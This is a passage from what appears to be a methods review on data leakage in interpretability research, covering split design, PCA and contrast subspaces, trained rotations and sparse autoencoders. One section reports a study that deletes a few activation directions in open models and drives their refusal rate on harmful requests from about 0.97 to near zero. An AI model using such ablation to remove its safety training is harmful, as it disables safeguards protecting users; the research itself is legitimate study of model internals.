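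The leaky accuracy is also useless for choosing a layer, because it depends on how easily the probe can recognise the question at each layer as well as on how clearly the layer represents the conflict. Yen chose layer 20 based on held-out accuracy under the row split. The probe from that layer reached an AUROC of only 0.63 at separating 108 claims that restored the true year from 62 that copied the altered one, while the layer-28 probe reached 0.98.

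A clean split would probably not have improved the choice. Averaged over 20 splits by example, accuracy on NQ-Swap was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28, so even a clean score on the training task poorly predicted performance on the new one. The 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it looks. At layer 28, 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same claims. After a correction for testing 21 layers, only layer 28 beat random directions, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. Probes trained directly on the claims, with folds grouped by person, scored at least 0.98 at every layer. Yen concludes that a high AUROC on such a small contrast does not show that the two kinds of conflict share a mechanism.

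The same mistake can distort a score. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper made two rows from each pair of replies and split the data by row. One probe read single replies. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set with the opposite label. The probe scored 21.75%. A probe that copied the other reply's label in those cases and guessed on the rest would have scored 13%.

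Kirin's other probe used the difference between the two replies' activations. Each pair supplied this difference and its exact negative, with opposite labels. Any linear probe without an intercept that classifies one correctly also gets the other right. This probe scored 84.5%. When Kirin split by pair, the single-reply probe rose to 54.9% and the difference probe fell to 61.5%. The corrected runs also used far more data, so these gaps are only rough measures of inflation. The first version had presented the single-reply probe's below-chance score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, but Kirin has withdrawn that conclusion.

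A suspiciously low score deserves the same check as a suspiciously high one, because near-copies with opposite labels tend to lower the score, while near-copies that share a label, such as prompts made from the same harmful template, raise it.

### Grouped and random folds on the same data

Near-copies on both sides of a split sometimes make almost no difference. Hai and Li trained probes on six models to detect demographic markers. They built 340 contexts from professions, traits and activities, and wrote versions of each with a contrasting pair of markers, such as "man" and "woman", and with neutral words, such as "person". Their usual folds keep all versions of a context on the same side of the split.

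They compared these folds with random ones on identical data for two of the models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large. When 30% of the sentences had a marker, random folds raised the AUROC by at most 0.011. When every sentence had one, the AUROC was close to 1 with both kinds of fold, and the difference was below 0.0001.

Hai and Li attribute the small gap to their design, in which recognising a context does not reveal the label. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yen's pairs have the same balance. The strength of the signal presumably matters too. In sentences with markers, the two groups were 8 to 40 standard deviations apart, so memorising contexts would add little to a probe's score. Hai and Li still recommend grouped folds by default and suggest using the gap between grouped and random scores as an easy way to measure leakage.

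Hai and Li measure separation with the Mahalanobis distance, s = √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ), where Δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. The naive estimate computes Δ once and uses it on both sides of Σ⁻¹, so its chance errors are squared and cannot cancel. With 768 dimensions, 300 examples and no true difference, they obtained a separation of 3.24, which would imply an AUROC of 0.99 if taken at face value. The noise formula for a difference of means gives nearly the same value for two classes of 150, √(768 × 2/150) = 3.2.

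Hai and Li remedy this with cross-fitting. They divide the data into halves A and B, estimate a difference on each, and compute Δ_Aᵀ Σ_A⁻¹ Δ_B, averaged over four random divisions. Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages to zero. The estimate in the same test fell to 0.50, which is within sampling noise of zero. In their synthetic tests with many dimensions per example, the median relative error was 0.08 with cross-fitting and 0.75 without it.

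The halves used for cross-fitting are independent only if no unit is in both, so a team should form them by template or pair as well. Even then, cross-fitting does not remove regularities that all the templates share. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their sentences, the AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, but the cross-fitted separations fell by about half. For age in GPT-2 Small, the separation fell from 18.8 to 7.6.

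### Why exact-match deduplication is not enough

Many teams check a split by confirming that no evaluation prompt appears word for word in the fit set. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) shows how weak this check can be. The paper is about classifying medical urgency in Kinyarwanda text, not interpretability, but its data came from templates, as many probing datasets do. A generator produced a million rows by wrapping 184 phrases in different greetings, times and closing lines.

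One holdout separated the rows by phrase family. Exact-text overlap and family overlap with training were both zero, but all 114,321 evaluation rows contained a phrase that also appeared in training, and the phrase determined the label. The project's split file had listed this overlap from the start, but people had checked only the two zero counts. Bayizere does not measure how much the overlap inflated a score.

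For the second version of the corpus, Bayizere grouped phrases whenever one contained another. This still missed phrases that described the same symptoms in the first and third person. The two phrasings for a fever with a rash have a word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words) of 0.40, well below the project's near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. According to the project's notes, the phrasings were in separate groups for 60 of 61 such concepts. No reasonable similarity threshold would have caught them, so Bayizere merged them using the record of which phrases were written for which concept. An interpretability team often has an equivalent record in the script that filled its templates, or in the prompt it used to get ten variations on a seed prompt from a language model.

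Strict grouping can reveal how few distinct examples a dataset contains. One evaluation set had 17,942 rows but only nine distinct sentences. Four of those sentences belonged to the most urgent class, so misclassifying one would lower recall for that class by about 25 percentage points.

Bayizere also made two splits of the second corpus. Each was clean by itself, but every evaluation row in either split appeared in the other's training set. An interpretability team would create the same problem by training its SAE under one random split and its probe under another.

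### Choosing the unit and searching for near-copies

1. Write down the claim and name what will be new when it applies, such as a question, a template or a speaker.

2. Give every row the identifiers of its seed, template, pair, source document and conversation. Merge rows that share any identifier the claim treats as new, and keep merging until no such identifier is in two groups.

3. Search the text for copies that the identifiers missed. Compare what the model actually received, since cutting inputs to 384 tokens made both members of 8% of Kirin's held-out pairs identical. Ignore case and punctuation, replace names and numbers with placeholders, and compare short word sequences. Read the most similar pairs from different groups and merge the real copies.

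4. Assign whole groups to sets once, for every component. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends using a stable hash, a fixed function that turns each group's name into a number. A seeded shuffle can silently move old prompts between sets when the dataset grows.

5. Search the activations. Centre and scale them with fit-set statistics, because otherwise a few huge coordinates can make all activations look alike. For each evaluation row, find the nearest fit row by cosine similarity, and read the prompts behind the closest matches. Don't merge groups on this evidence alone. Two unrelated harmful requests should be close together if the model represents harmfulness, and merging them would remove the signal that the probe is meant to find.

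6. Report the share of evaluation rows that have a group-mate in the fit set. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), an image benchmark that groups near-duplicates by comparing image hashes, gives 0.75 for a random split and zero for its grouped split.

7. Score the probe with grouped and with random folds. Investigate a large gap in either direction, and also a nearly perfect score without a gap. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a probe on captions fell from an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.730 once both classes had the same formatting, a cue that grouping by source would have left in place.

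## PCA bases and learned subspaces

After assigning every prompt to a set, a team often starts by fitting a subspace, a few directions that should hold whatever matters in an activation with thousands of dimensions. Researchers use "subspace" for the results of three different fits. *Unlabelled PCA* finds the directions along which activations vary most. A *contrast basis* comes from applying PCA, or the closely related singular value decomposition (SVD), to class averages or to differences between matched activations, so it depends on class labels. For a *trained rotation*, an optimiser adjusts a set of directions until swapping the activation components along them between two prompts changes the model's output in the intended way. Including evaluation data in the fit can inflate a different score in each case.

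### PCA on unlabelled activations

PCA with k directions finds the matrix V with orthonormal columns that minimises Σ‖(x − μ) − VVᵀ(x − μ)‖² over the fit data. If the fit data include evaluation examples, those examples can change the mean μ and the directions in V. They can also change k if the team chooses k from the resulting variance curve.

To keep the evaluation activations out of the fit, the team computes the mean μ and the principal directions V on the fit set, then subtracts this μ from the evaluation activations. Held-out variance explained uses the usual formula, with both sums taken over the evaluation set and the fit-set μ in place of the evaluation-set mean.

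Adding a direction to a PCA basis never increases the reconstruction error, even on new data, so the variance explained on held-out data has no peak that would indicate the best rank k. Many teams instead keep enough directions to explain 95% of the variance. Applied to the fit set, this rule tends to keep too few, because the directions explain more of the variance there than in held-out data. A team can apply the rule to the selection set and report the variance explained at that rank on the evaluation set. If the subspace feeds a probe, the probe's score on the selection set is a better guide to k.

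Hayir, Crawford and Lu (2026) directly compare leaky and strict PCA in *MorphoHELM*, though in microscopy rather than language models. They benchmark methods that turn images of chemically treated cells into vectors. Their standard pipeline scales each plate of samples, fits PCA with 64 components on the whole dataset and then searches for samples that received the same compound. For a stricter version, they fitted PCA only on data from the laboratory that supplied the query and searched the samples from all the other laboratories. Across 301 compounds and 11 laboratories, they report "nearly identical results and unchanged model rankings".

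The earlier reasoning about labels predicts this result, because PCA is fitted without the compound labels that the score depends on. The dataset has 64,485 samples, or about 5,900 per laboratory, which is plenty for estimating 64 directions. The comparison doesn't isolate leakage perfectly, because the strict basis also came from less data and from a single laboratory. But those differences would normally lower the strict score, so they make the null result more convincing. Hayir and colleagues did not compare variance explained, so the result doesn't show whether leakage affects it.

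Whether to use PCA at all mattered much more to Hayir and colleagues than which data to fit it on. Without PCA, neural-network representations became much more competitive with a set of hand-designed measurements and outperformed them in several tests. Hayir and colleagues also defend the global fit for their own purpose, integrating an existing collection of data. They advise fitting on seen data only when a team will apply old components to new samples.

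Language-model researchers also fit PCA on all their data before cross-validating. In *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026) tried to predict brain activity, recorded with electrodes while thirty people read sentences, from the activations of the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. They fitted PCA on the activations for all 12,200 words, reducing each from 3,584 dimensions to 50. They then divided the sentences into five folds and trained a separate linear probe for each reader. In the highest frequency band, predictions on held-out sentences had an average rank correlation of 0.183 with the measured activity, compared with 0.020 for a single probe for all readers.

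The words in each test fold had therefore helped to determine the basis, which is estimation leakage. Subramanian and colleagues did not compare this basis with one refitted inside each fold, but one of their controls puts a limit on the leak's effect. When they replaced the PCA directions with 50 random perpendicular ones, which contain no information from the test sentences, the correlation was 0.179. So the leak added at most about 0.004 to the correlation, unless a PCA basis fitted without the test fold would do worse than a random one. That estimate rests on a single run, and it doesn't cover the choice of layer 24, which they picked as the best of eight layers.

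### When a simplified model stops matching the original

Even a cleanly fitted basis may describe only inputs that resemble the fit set. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) investigated this with transformers they had trained on controlled datasets. The tasks included code completion and Dyck languages, which are sequences of brackets where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening one. The researchers simplified the models' internal representations with tools such as SVD and clustering, then checked how closely each simplified model matched the original's behaviour.

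Friedman and colleagues consistently found that the simplified models were more faithful to the originals in-distribution than on tests of systematic generalisation, where the inputs differ in kind from the training data. In some tests the original model generalised and the simplified one failed, while in others the simplified model generalised better than the original.

A basis can score worse on a new kind of sequence than on the sequences used to fit it because of distribution shift, but also because it overfitted those sequences. Scoring one basis on four datasets would separate the causes. The drop from the fit sequences to other sequences from the model's training data measures how far the basis has overfitted. The drop from those to fresh sequences from the same distribution reflects the model's familiarity with its training data. The remaining drop, from fresh sequences to a new kind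 of sequence, is due to distribution shift. A basis with only a few directions, fitted to many token activations, should overfit very little.

SVD can also discard a low-variance feature that matters for rare structures. A stricter split would show that the simplified model fails on those structures, but it would not restore the feature to the basis.

### Bases built from class averages and contrasts

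A contrast basis ignores most of the variation in the activations. PCA on the average activations of C classes finds the directions along which those averages differ most, of which there are at most C − 1 after centring. For matched pairs, the basis instead consists of the leading singular directions of a matrix whose columns are the differences x⁺ − x⁻. With two classes, PCA on the averages gives one direction, the difference of means, which separates even pure noise almost perfectly when scored on the small dataset used to fit it.

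The basis can therefore contain information from both the activations and the class labels of the evaluation data. The team should compute the averages or differences on the fit set and choose the rank on the selection set. It can then compute new class averages from the evaluation set and measure how much of their spread lies in the fitted subspace.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) uses class averages to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of line length. In fixed-width text, the model predicts line breaks in the right places although it receives only a list of tokens. The researchers averaged its layer-2 activations separately for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. PCA on these 150 averages gave six directions that captured 95% of the variance among the averages. The same directions may explain much less of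 the variance in individual activations.

The noise in such a basis depends on how many tokens go into each average. If single activations with the same character count have total variance T, an average over m independent tokens has noise variance T/m. Suppose the real differences between counts have a variance of 1% of T. With 100 tokens per count, the noise variance equals the signal variance, and with 10,000 it is a hundredth as large. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the effective m is smaller than the token count. A team with a large corpus can still make this kind of overfitting negligible, but a team with 50 prompts per class cannot.

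Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the top k directions from one early layer and compared the increase in prediction error with that from deleting k random directions. The effect was large only when the next token was a line break. This is better evidence than a large overall effect, because general damage to the model should also have affected other tokens. They also took a prompt with 42 characters on its last line and shifted its activations towards the averages for other character counts. Shifting them only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change the model's line-break prediction.

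They warn that a subspace found with PCA may also carry unrelated features, so deleting it can remove more than the researcher intended. They consider this less likely here because the model represents the character count on most tokens.

### Centring and rank in a refusal subspace

Centring is harmless in unlabelled PCA, but when the basis is fitted to differences between pairs, it can remove the effect under study. If a concept shifts every pair in the same direction, that shift is the mean of the differences, so subtracting the mean leaves only the variation among the differences.

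In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) studies what safety training changes inside three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracts the base model's activation from that of the safety-trained version. The effective rank of these differences is the number of singular directions needed to account for 95% of their sum of squares.

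In the usual version of this comparison, the safety-trained model receives a chat template (the markup that identifies the user's turn) and the base model receives plain text, so part of the measured difference is due to formatting. When both models received the template, the effective rank fell by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, to between 12 and 17. The formatting difference is a confound, not leakage, and holding out prompts would not have removed it.

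When Nakamura subtracted the mean difference before the SVD, the effective rank rose to between 76 and 80. Most of the apparent concentration had come from one average shift. Both the centred and uncentred ranks are valid, but only the uncentred rank includes that shift, so a team should decide whether to centre before it sees the ranks.

The higher figure is also more likely to depend on the sample. After centring, 200 differences span at most 199 directions, and a rank of 78 is already about two-fifths of that maximum. Nakamura reports that the uncentred rank levels off in one Llama layer, with 16 at 100 prompts and 17 at 200. A dominant mean would keep that number stable even if the remaining directions were poorly estimated. In layer 24 of Qwen, the full sample gave a rank of 49, while bootstrap resamples, which contain about 126 different prompts each, averaged 36, so the rank in that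 layer still seems to be growing with the number of prompts. A held-out variance curve would show how many of the directions are real.

The average shift was also mostly unrelated to safety, because benign requests produced it too. Nakamura therefore subtracted the average difference for 200 benign requests from the difference for each harmful request. The leading direction then resembled the "refusal direction" from earlier work, which is the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts in the safety-trained model. The cosine similarity was between 0.50 and 0.86, compared with 0.18 to 0.39 without the subtraction.

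Some of that agreement follows from the definitions, because the average column of the corrected matrix equals the refusal direction minus the same harmful-versus-benign difference in the base model. Both directions also use the same 400 prompts, so they share chance errors, though these are probably small next to a contrast as strong as harmful versus benign. Estimating each direction on a different half of the prompts would remove the shared errors, much as Hai and Li's cross-fitting does for distances.

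Nakamura used clean data for the causal test. The subspace came from the 200 harmful requests, with the template applied to both models but without the benign correction. Nakamura deleted its top k directions over a band of middle layers and counted refusals on 100 other harmful prompts. Deleting the top three directions lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 0.99 to 0.00, whereas deleting three random directions left it at 0.99. The other two models needed more directions deleted, as the refusal rates below show.

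| Directions deleted | Llama, fitted | Llama, random | Qwen, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The held-out prompts show that the subspace works beyond the requests used to fit it, provided that none of them is a near-copy of those requests. Choosing the k with the largest effect from this table would be selection leakage, but Nakamura publishes the whole curve, and a search over six ranks could not produce a fall from 0.97 to 0.03. The curve also shows why variance is a poor guide to k, since the second direction in Llama had almost no effect when deleted alone, although it ranks higher by variance than other directions that did have an effect.

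The test counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of 15 phrases, so a model that produced only nonsense would also have scored zero. Nakamura checked 150 Llama replies with a language-model judge, which agreed with the phrase matching every time. Those replies came from the intact model and from versions with three or five directions deleted, which still refused most requests.

### Rotations trained to make an intervention succeed

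Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace that controls one variable in the model's computation. It uses pairs of prompts, a base and a source, that differ in that variable and have activations h_b and h_s. The intervention replaces h_b with h_b + RᵀPR(h_s − h_b), where R is a rotation and P keeps k of the rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero. The base activation thus takes the source's values inside the subspace and keeps its own elsewhere. Training adjusts R to maximise the probability of the answer that the swapped variable implies. Centring the activations doesn't change the intervention, because the subtracted constant cancels in h_s − h_b.

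Interchange accuracy, the score usually reported, is the share of pairs for which the model gives the target answer. The optimiser fits nearly the same quantity, so the score on the training pairs can be high for that reason alone. A clean test uses one set of pairs for training, another for choosing the layer, token position, rank and seed, and a third for the final score. No prompt should appear in more than one set, even with a different partner.

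*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used this procedure to look for the carried digit in addition. The study compared two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after all training, including reinforcement learning. Both versions write out their working column by column.

Suppose the ones column is 3 + 4 = 7 in one problem and 8 + 9 = 17 in another. The model writes a 7 in both, but only the second problem carries a 1. If the tens column of the first problem is 2 + 3, swapping in the second problem's carry should change the first answer's tens digit from 5 to 6 and leave its other digits unchanged.

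Dalton learned the rotations and the rank from 1,024 such pairs and used 256 separate tuning pairs to choose among four layers, two positions and three seeds. On 64 held-out pairs, the intervention gave the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) with the fine-tuned version and eight pairs (12.5%) with the final one, compared with 3.1% and 9.4% on the tuning pairs. With only 64 held-out pairs, both differences are within chance. If choosing on the tuning pairs inflated the scores, the effect is too small to detect here.

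The result shows that the intervention failed, but not why. The learned subspaces covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions, and specifying a subspace of that size takes around 4.2 million free parameters. With 1,024 training pairs, the optimiser could easily have overfit. Dalton doesn't report interchange accuracy on the training pairs. High accuracy would mean that the rotation had fitted those pairs without finding the carry, while low accuracy would mean that the optimiser never found a working swap. Dalton also notes that the carry may be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case this method would miss it.

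Dalton also used separate problems for selection and testing when it studied a simpler method, which copies whole activations from one problem to another. The study compared 93 combinations of layer and span length on 16 development problems. On 64 new problems, the best-ranked combination had an average effect of about zero and never produced the complete predicted answer. Reporting only the development results could easily have made that combination look effective.

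### What a random subspace of equal rank controls for

Many ablation studies compare the fitted subspace with a random subspace of the same rank k. This comparison shows whether deleting k arbitrary directions would have the same effect. It does not correct for leakage, because the random subspace is not fitted to any data, so its score is not inflated.

Let A be the fitted subspace's score on the data used to fit it, B its score on new data, and R the random subspace's score. The reported advantage is A − R = (B − R) + (A − B), where B − R is the real advantage and A − B is the inflation. Comparing against a random subspace gives only their sum. In the earlier calculation on 200 noise activations, the top ten PCA directions explained about 7% of the variance in-sample, almost thirty times the 0.24% that ten random directions would explain. The PCA directions also explain only 0.24% on new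 data, so the whole advantage is inflation.

The same equation explains why the random basis was informative in the brain-activity study. A − R was only 0.004 there, so any inflation must be small unless B − R is negative. In Nakamura's experiment the advantage is large, and the evidence that it is real comes from the held-out prompts rather than the random directions.

A random subspace of equal rank is also a lenient control for the size of an intervention. A random subspace of k dimensions holds on average k/d of the total variance, or 0.5% for 20 directions out of 4,096. The leading directions of a fitted basis may hold far more, so deleting them changes the activations more and can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the concept. A stricter control moves the activations by the same distance as the intervention being tested. Dalton used this control when pushing activations along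 the direction that a probe had found for the carry, comparing it with equal steps along three random perpendicular directions. The probe's direction affected the answer no more than the random ones did.

To measure the inflation, a team can score the same subspace on new data or repeat the entire fit after destroying the signal. For class averages, the team can shuffle the class labels before computing the averages. For a trained rotation, it can train on randomly reassigned target answers. For PCA fitted without labels, it can shuffle each coordinate separately across examples, which preserves each coordinate's variance but removes the correlations between coordinates.

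Randomly swapping the two members of each pair does not work as a shuffled control for the SVD of paired differences if the differences are not centred. Swapping only reverses the sign of some columns, which leaves the singular directions unchanged, so the shuffled run would reproduce the original subspace, including its signal.

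## Sparse autoencoders: the training data and the choice of latents

An SAE takes much longer to fit than a PCA basis, so most teams download one or train one once and reuse it. Evaluation data can then affect the result in two ways. In *dictionary-training overlap*, the SAE's training text includes the evaluation prompts or near-copies of them. In *selection leakage*, the team chooses latents by how they behave on the evaluation set. Keeping the evaluation prompts out of the training text prevents overlap but not selection leakage.

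### Why overlap matters more with a small training set

Suppose the harmfulness team's 1,000 prompts contain 50,000 tokens and make up 0.01% of an SAE's 500 million training tokens. If the SAE has 16,384 latents and 80 of them are active on each token, an average latent fires about 2.4 million times during training, but only about 240 of those times on the prompts. Fitting chance patterns in those 240 activations would barely reduce the training loss.

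Suppose the team trains the same SAE on the prompts alone. Those 240 firings are then the only evidence for a direction with 2,304 coordinates in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Training also passes over a small dataset many times, whereas a large run may use each activation only once.

If the team keeps only the last token of each prompt, it has 1,000 activations for 16,384 latents, so the SAE could give every activation its own latent. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one latent active at a time could reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything. With 1,000 training activations, 1,000 latents could be enough to reconstruct them perfectly, even if none of those latents fired on a new prompt.

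A large training set reduces leakage more for common latents than for rare ones. A latent for questions about nerve agents might fire only 500 times in 500 million tokens of general text. If the training set also includes the evaluation prompts, and they activate the latent another 100 times, they supply a sixth of its training examples. A score for that latent alone could be noticeably too high, even if the average over all latents is not.

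### How far a dictionary depends on its data

These estimates assume that a small change in the training text has little effect on the SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested much larger changes by training four kinds of SAE on three language models, with 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations from web text.

SAEs needed surprisingly little training data to reconstruct activations well. For one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was 0.993 after training on 5 million activations and 0.995 after training on 500 million. That SAE had more than a thousand latents active on each token, which makes reconstruction easy, but sparser SAEs trained on little data also came close to their full-data scores.

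The individual latents depended much more on the data. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent from a smaller run with one from the 500-million run by cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as recovered if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7. The table gives the share of latents recovered on Gemma-2-2B for the basic ReLU design and for BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token.

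| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Without the similarity threshold, the encoder and decoder pairings already agreed for 67% of BatchTopK latents at 5 million activations. But latents paired this way can respond to different things. One pair matched a latent for medical vocabulary with one for mathematical expressions and code.

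Shorter training may explain some of the difference between budgets. Five million activations, used once in batches of 2,048, allow about 2,400 updates, compared with 244,000 for 500 million, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of steps as fixed. They also prove that an SAE trained on a random subsample approaches the full-data SAE as the data grow, but only if the dictionary that minimises the training loss is unique up to the order of its latents. Real SAEs may not meet that condition.

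Removing the evaluation prompts from the training text therefore barely worsens reconstruction. A claim about a particular latent depends more on the choice of training text than a reconstruction score does.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs and transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that predicts a module's output from its input. They tested dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B on three kinds of unfamiliar text: recent web pages, financial filings, and prompts written to provoke hallucinations. They also trained dictionaries from scratch on 100 million tokens of each kind.

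Deleting the 32 most important latents changed the model's output more with the new dictionaries than with the originals in ten of the twelve combinations of model, dictionary type and text. But substituting the new dictionaries' reconstructions for the original activations disturbed the model's predictions less in only six. In the worst case, a GPT-2 transcoder on the hallucination prompts, the change in prediction error rose from 0.047 to 0.276. Lim and colleagues also trained the original dictionaries further on five million tokens of the new text, which reduced the change in error in eleven cases and left it the same in the other.

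None of this is evidence of leakage, since a dictionary trained on financial filings may describe financial filings better. But if training on a kind of text can change faithfulness scores this much, any measurement of overlap has to separate that effect from memorization of particular prompts.

Lim and colleagues' method is closer to the small-dataset case. It leaves the encoder unchanged, rotates the decoder towards the main directions of about 2,048 activations from the new text, then refits the decoder with a penalised regression. For the GPT-2 SAE on the hallucination prompts, the change in error fell from 0.041 to 0.002. That SAE has 24,576 latents, so without the penalties the regression could reproduce 2,048 activations almost exactly. A team using this method should score it on other activations, unless the team's claim covers only that batch. The gain was much smaller for a public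 SAE with about 128,000 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, where the change in error fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

### An experiment to measure overlap

None of the SAE studies discussed here trained the same dictionary with and without its evaluation prompts, so the size of the overlap effect is still a matter of inference. The experiment would be straightforward. A team divides the evaluation prompts into halves P and Q, keeping near-copies together. It trains one SAE on general text plus P and another on the same general text plus Q, with the same architecture, token count, starting weights and data order. It then scores both SAEs on both halves:

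inflation = ½ [(S_P(P) − S_Q(P)) + (S_Q(Q) − S_P(Q))]

Here S_P(Q) is the score that the SAE trained with half P gets on half Q. Each difference compares two SAEs on the same prompts, so it doesn't matter if one half is harder. Both SAEs were also trained on the same amounts of harmful and benign text, so the effect of training on the topic should largely cancel. A third SAE, trained on the same total number of tokens but only on general text, would show how large that effect is.

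The team should repeat this with several random seeds, because the features an SAE learns depend heavily on the seed. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

The number of seeds the team needs depends on the score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations over three seeds of 0.001 for variance explained and 0.026 for the accuracy of a probe on a single latent. With five independent runs in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups would be about 0.0006 for variance explained and 0.016 for probe accuracy. The team could therefore detect even slight inflation in variance explained. Detecting an inflation of 0.01 in probe accuracy would take dozens of seeds, unless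 using the same starting weights and data order in both groups cancels most of the noise.

The compute required is modest. Noël trained six SAEs on 12 million tokens each in about four hours on one consumer graphics card, and Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a data-centre card for each SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A team could start with a small training set, where the effect should be largest, and add general text until the effect disappears.

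### Choosing latents by their scores

Selection leakage can occur with any dictionary, however carefully trained. Even an SAE trained before the evaluation prompts were written has thousands of latents to choose from, and the best of 16,384 pure-noise features would reach an AUROC of about 0.73 on 50 prompts per class.

Choosing latents by their causal effect has the same problem. Suppose the team deletes each latent in turn, measures the change in the refusal rate on the evaluation prompts, and reports the latent with the largest change. Each measurement m is the latent's true effect plus sampling error. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the errors have variance s², the expected true effect of a latent is

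m × τ² / (τ² + s²).

If the errors are typically twice as large as the true effects, the expected effect on new prompts is a fifth of the measured one. Using more prompts reduces s² and so reduces the exaggeration. In practice, a few latents may have much larger effects than a normal distribution would predict, and their measured effects would shrink less on new prompts.

Karvonen and colleagues choose latents in several ways in their benchmark. For probing, they keep the one, two or five latents whose average activation differs most between the classes. To remove knowledge of biology, they find latents that fire more often on biology texts than on Wikipedia, set them to negative values whenever they fire, and measure the model's accuracy on test questions. Choosing latents on running text and scoring them on questions usefully separates the selection data from the evaluation data, provided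 that the questions don't appear in the text.

Their test of causal editing, RAVEL, has a less obvious fitted component: a trained mask with one on-off entry per latent that determines which latents to copy from one city to another. A good mask makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. A mask over 65,000 latents can easily overfit, so the cities used to train it should differ from those used to score it.

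Choosing the number of latents that scores best can also cause leakage. Karvonen and colleagues delete sets of 5 to 500 latents, concentrate on sets of 20 because people can inspect that many by hand, and publish the results for every size.

### What frozen and random dictionaries can detect

A high score may also be weak evidence of what an SAE has learned. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions in which they fixed some weights at random values or kept them close to where they started. A *frozen decoder* has random directions, but training can still adjust the encoder. A *frozen encoder* has random input weights, but its threshold and the decoder are trained. A *soft-frozen decoder* starts from random directions and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with them.

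In their headline comparison, the controls scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for normal SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Interpretability here means label prediction, judged by a language model. These figures use the best control for each metric, and no single control did well on every metric. The table gives the full results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

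| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Picking the best of three controls after seeing the scores slightly favours the controls. Across all the models, layers and variants tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The controls come surprisingly close to the trained SAE but don't match it in most comparisons.

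The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because training can still change its directions considerably. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, while the probing score hardly changed, from 0.659 to 0.637.

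Such controls can show that something other than learned directions raises a metric. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. This could happen in two ways, which only new data can distinguish. A random latent may happen to fit the evaluation examples, in which case its score will fall on new ones. Or it may point partly along a direction that encodes the concept, in which case its score will hold up.

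The controls are poor detectors of leakage. If a team chooses latents on the evaluation set, this inflates the scores of both the normal SAE and the control, and the gap between them may still look reasonable. Overlap between the SAE's training data and the evaluation prompts is also hard to detect, because each control still has trainable parts that can adapt to those prompts. The fully trained SAE has more freedom to memorise them, so memorisation could account for some of its lead over the control.

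An SAE can also pass every leakage check and find the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. The four SAE designs they tested each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

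### When the dictionary determines where its effect is measured

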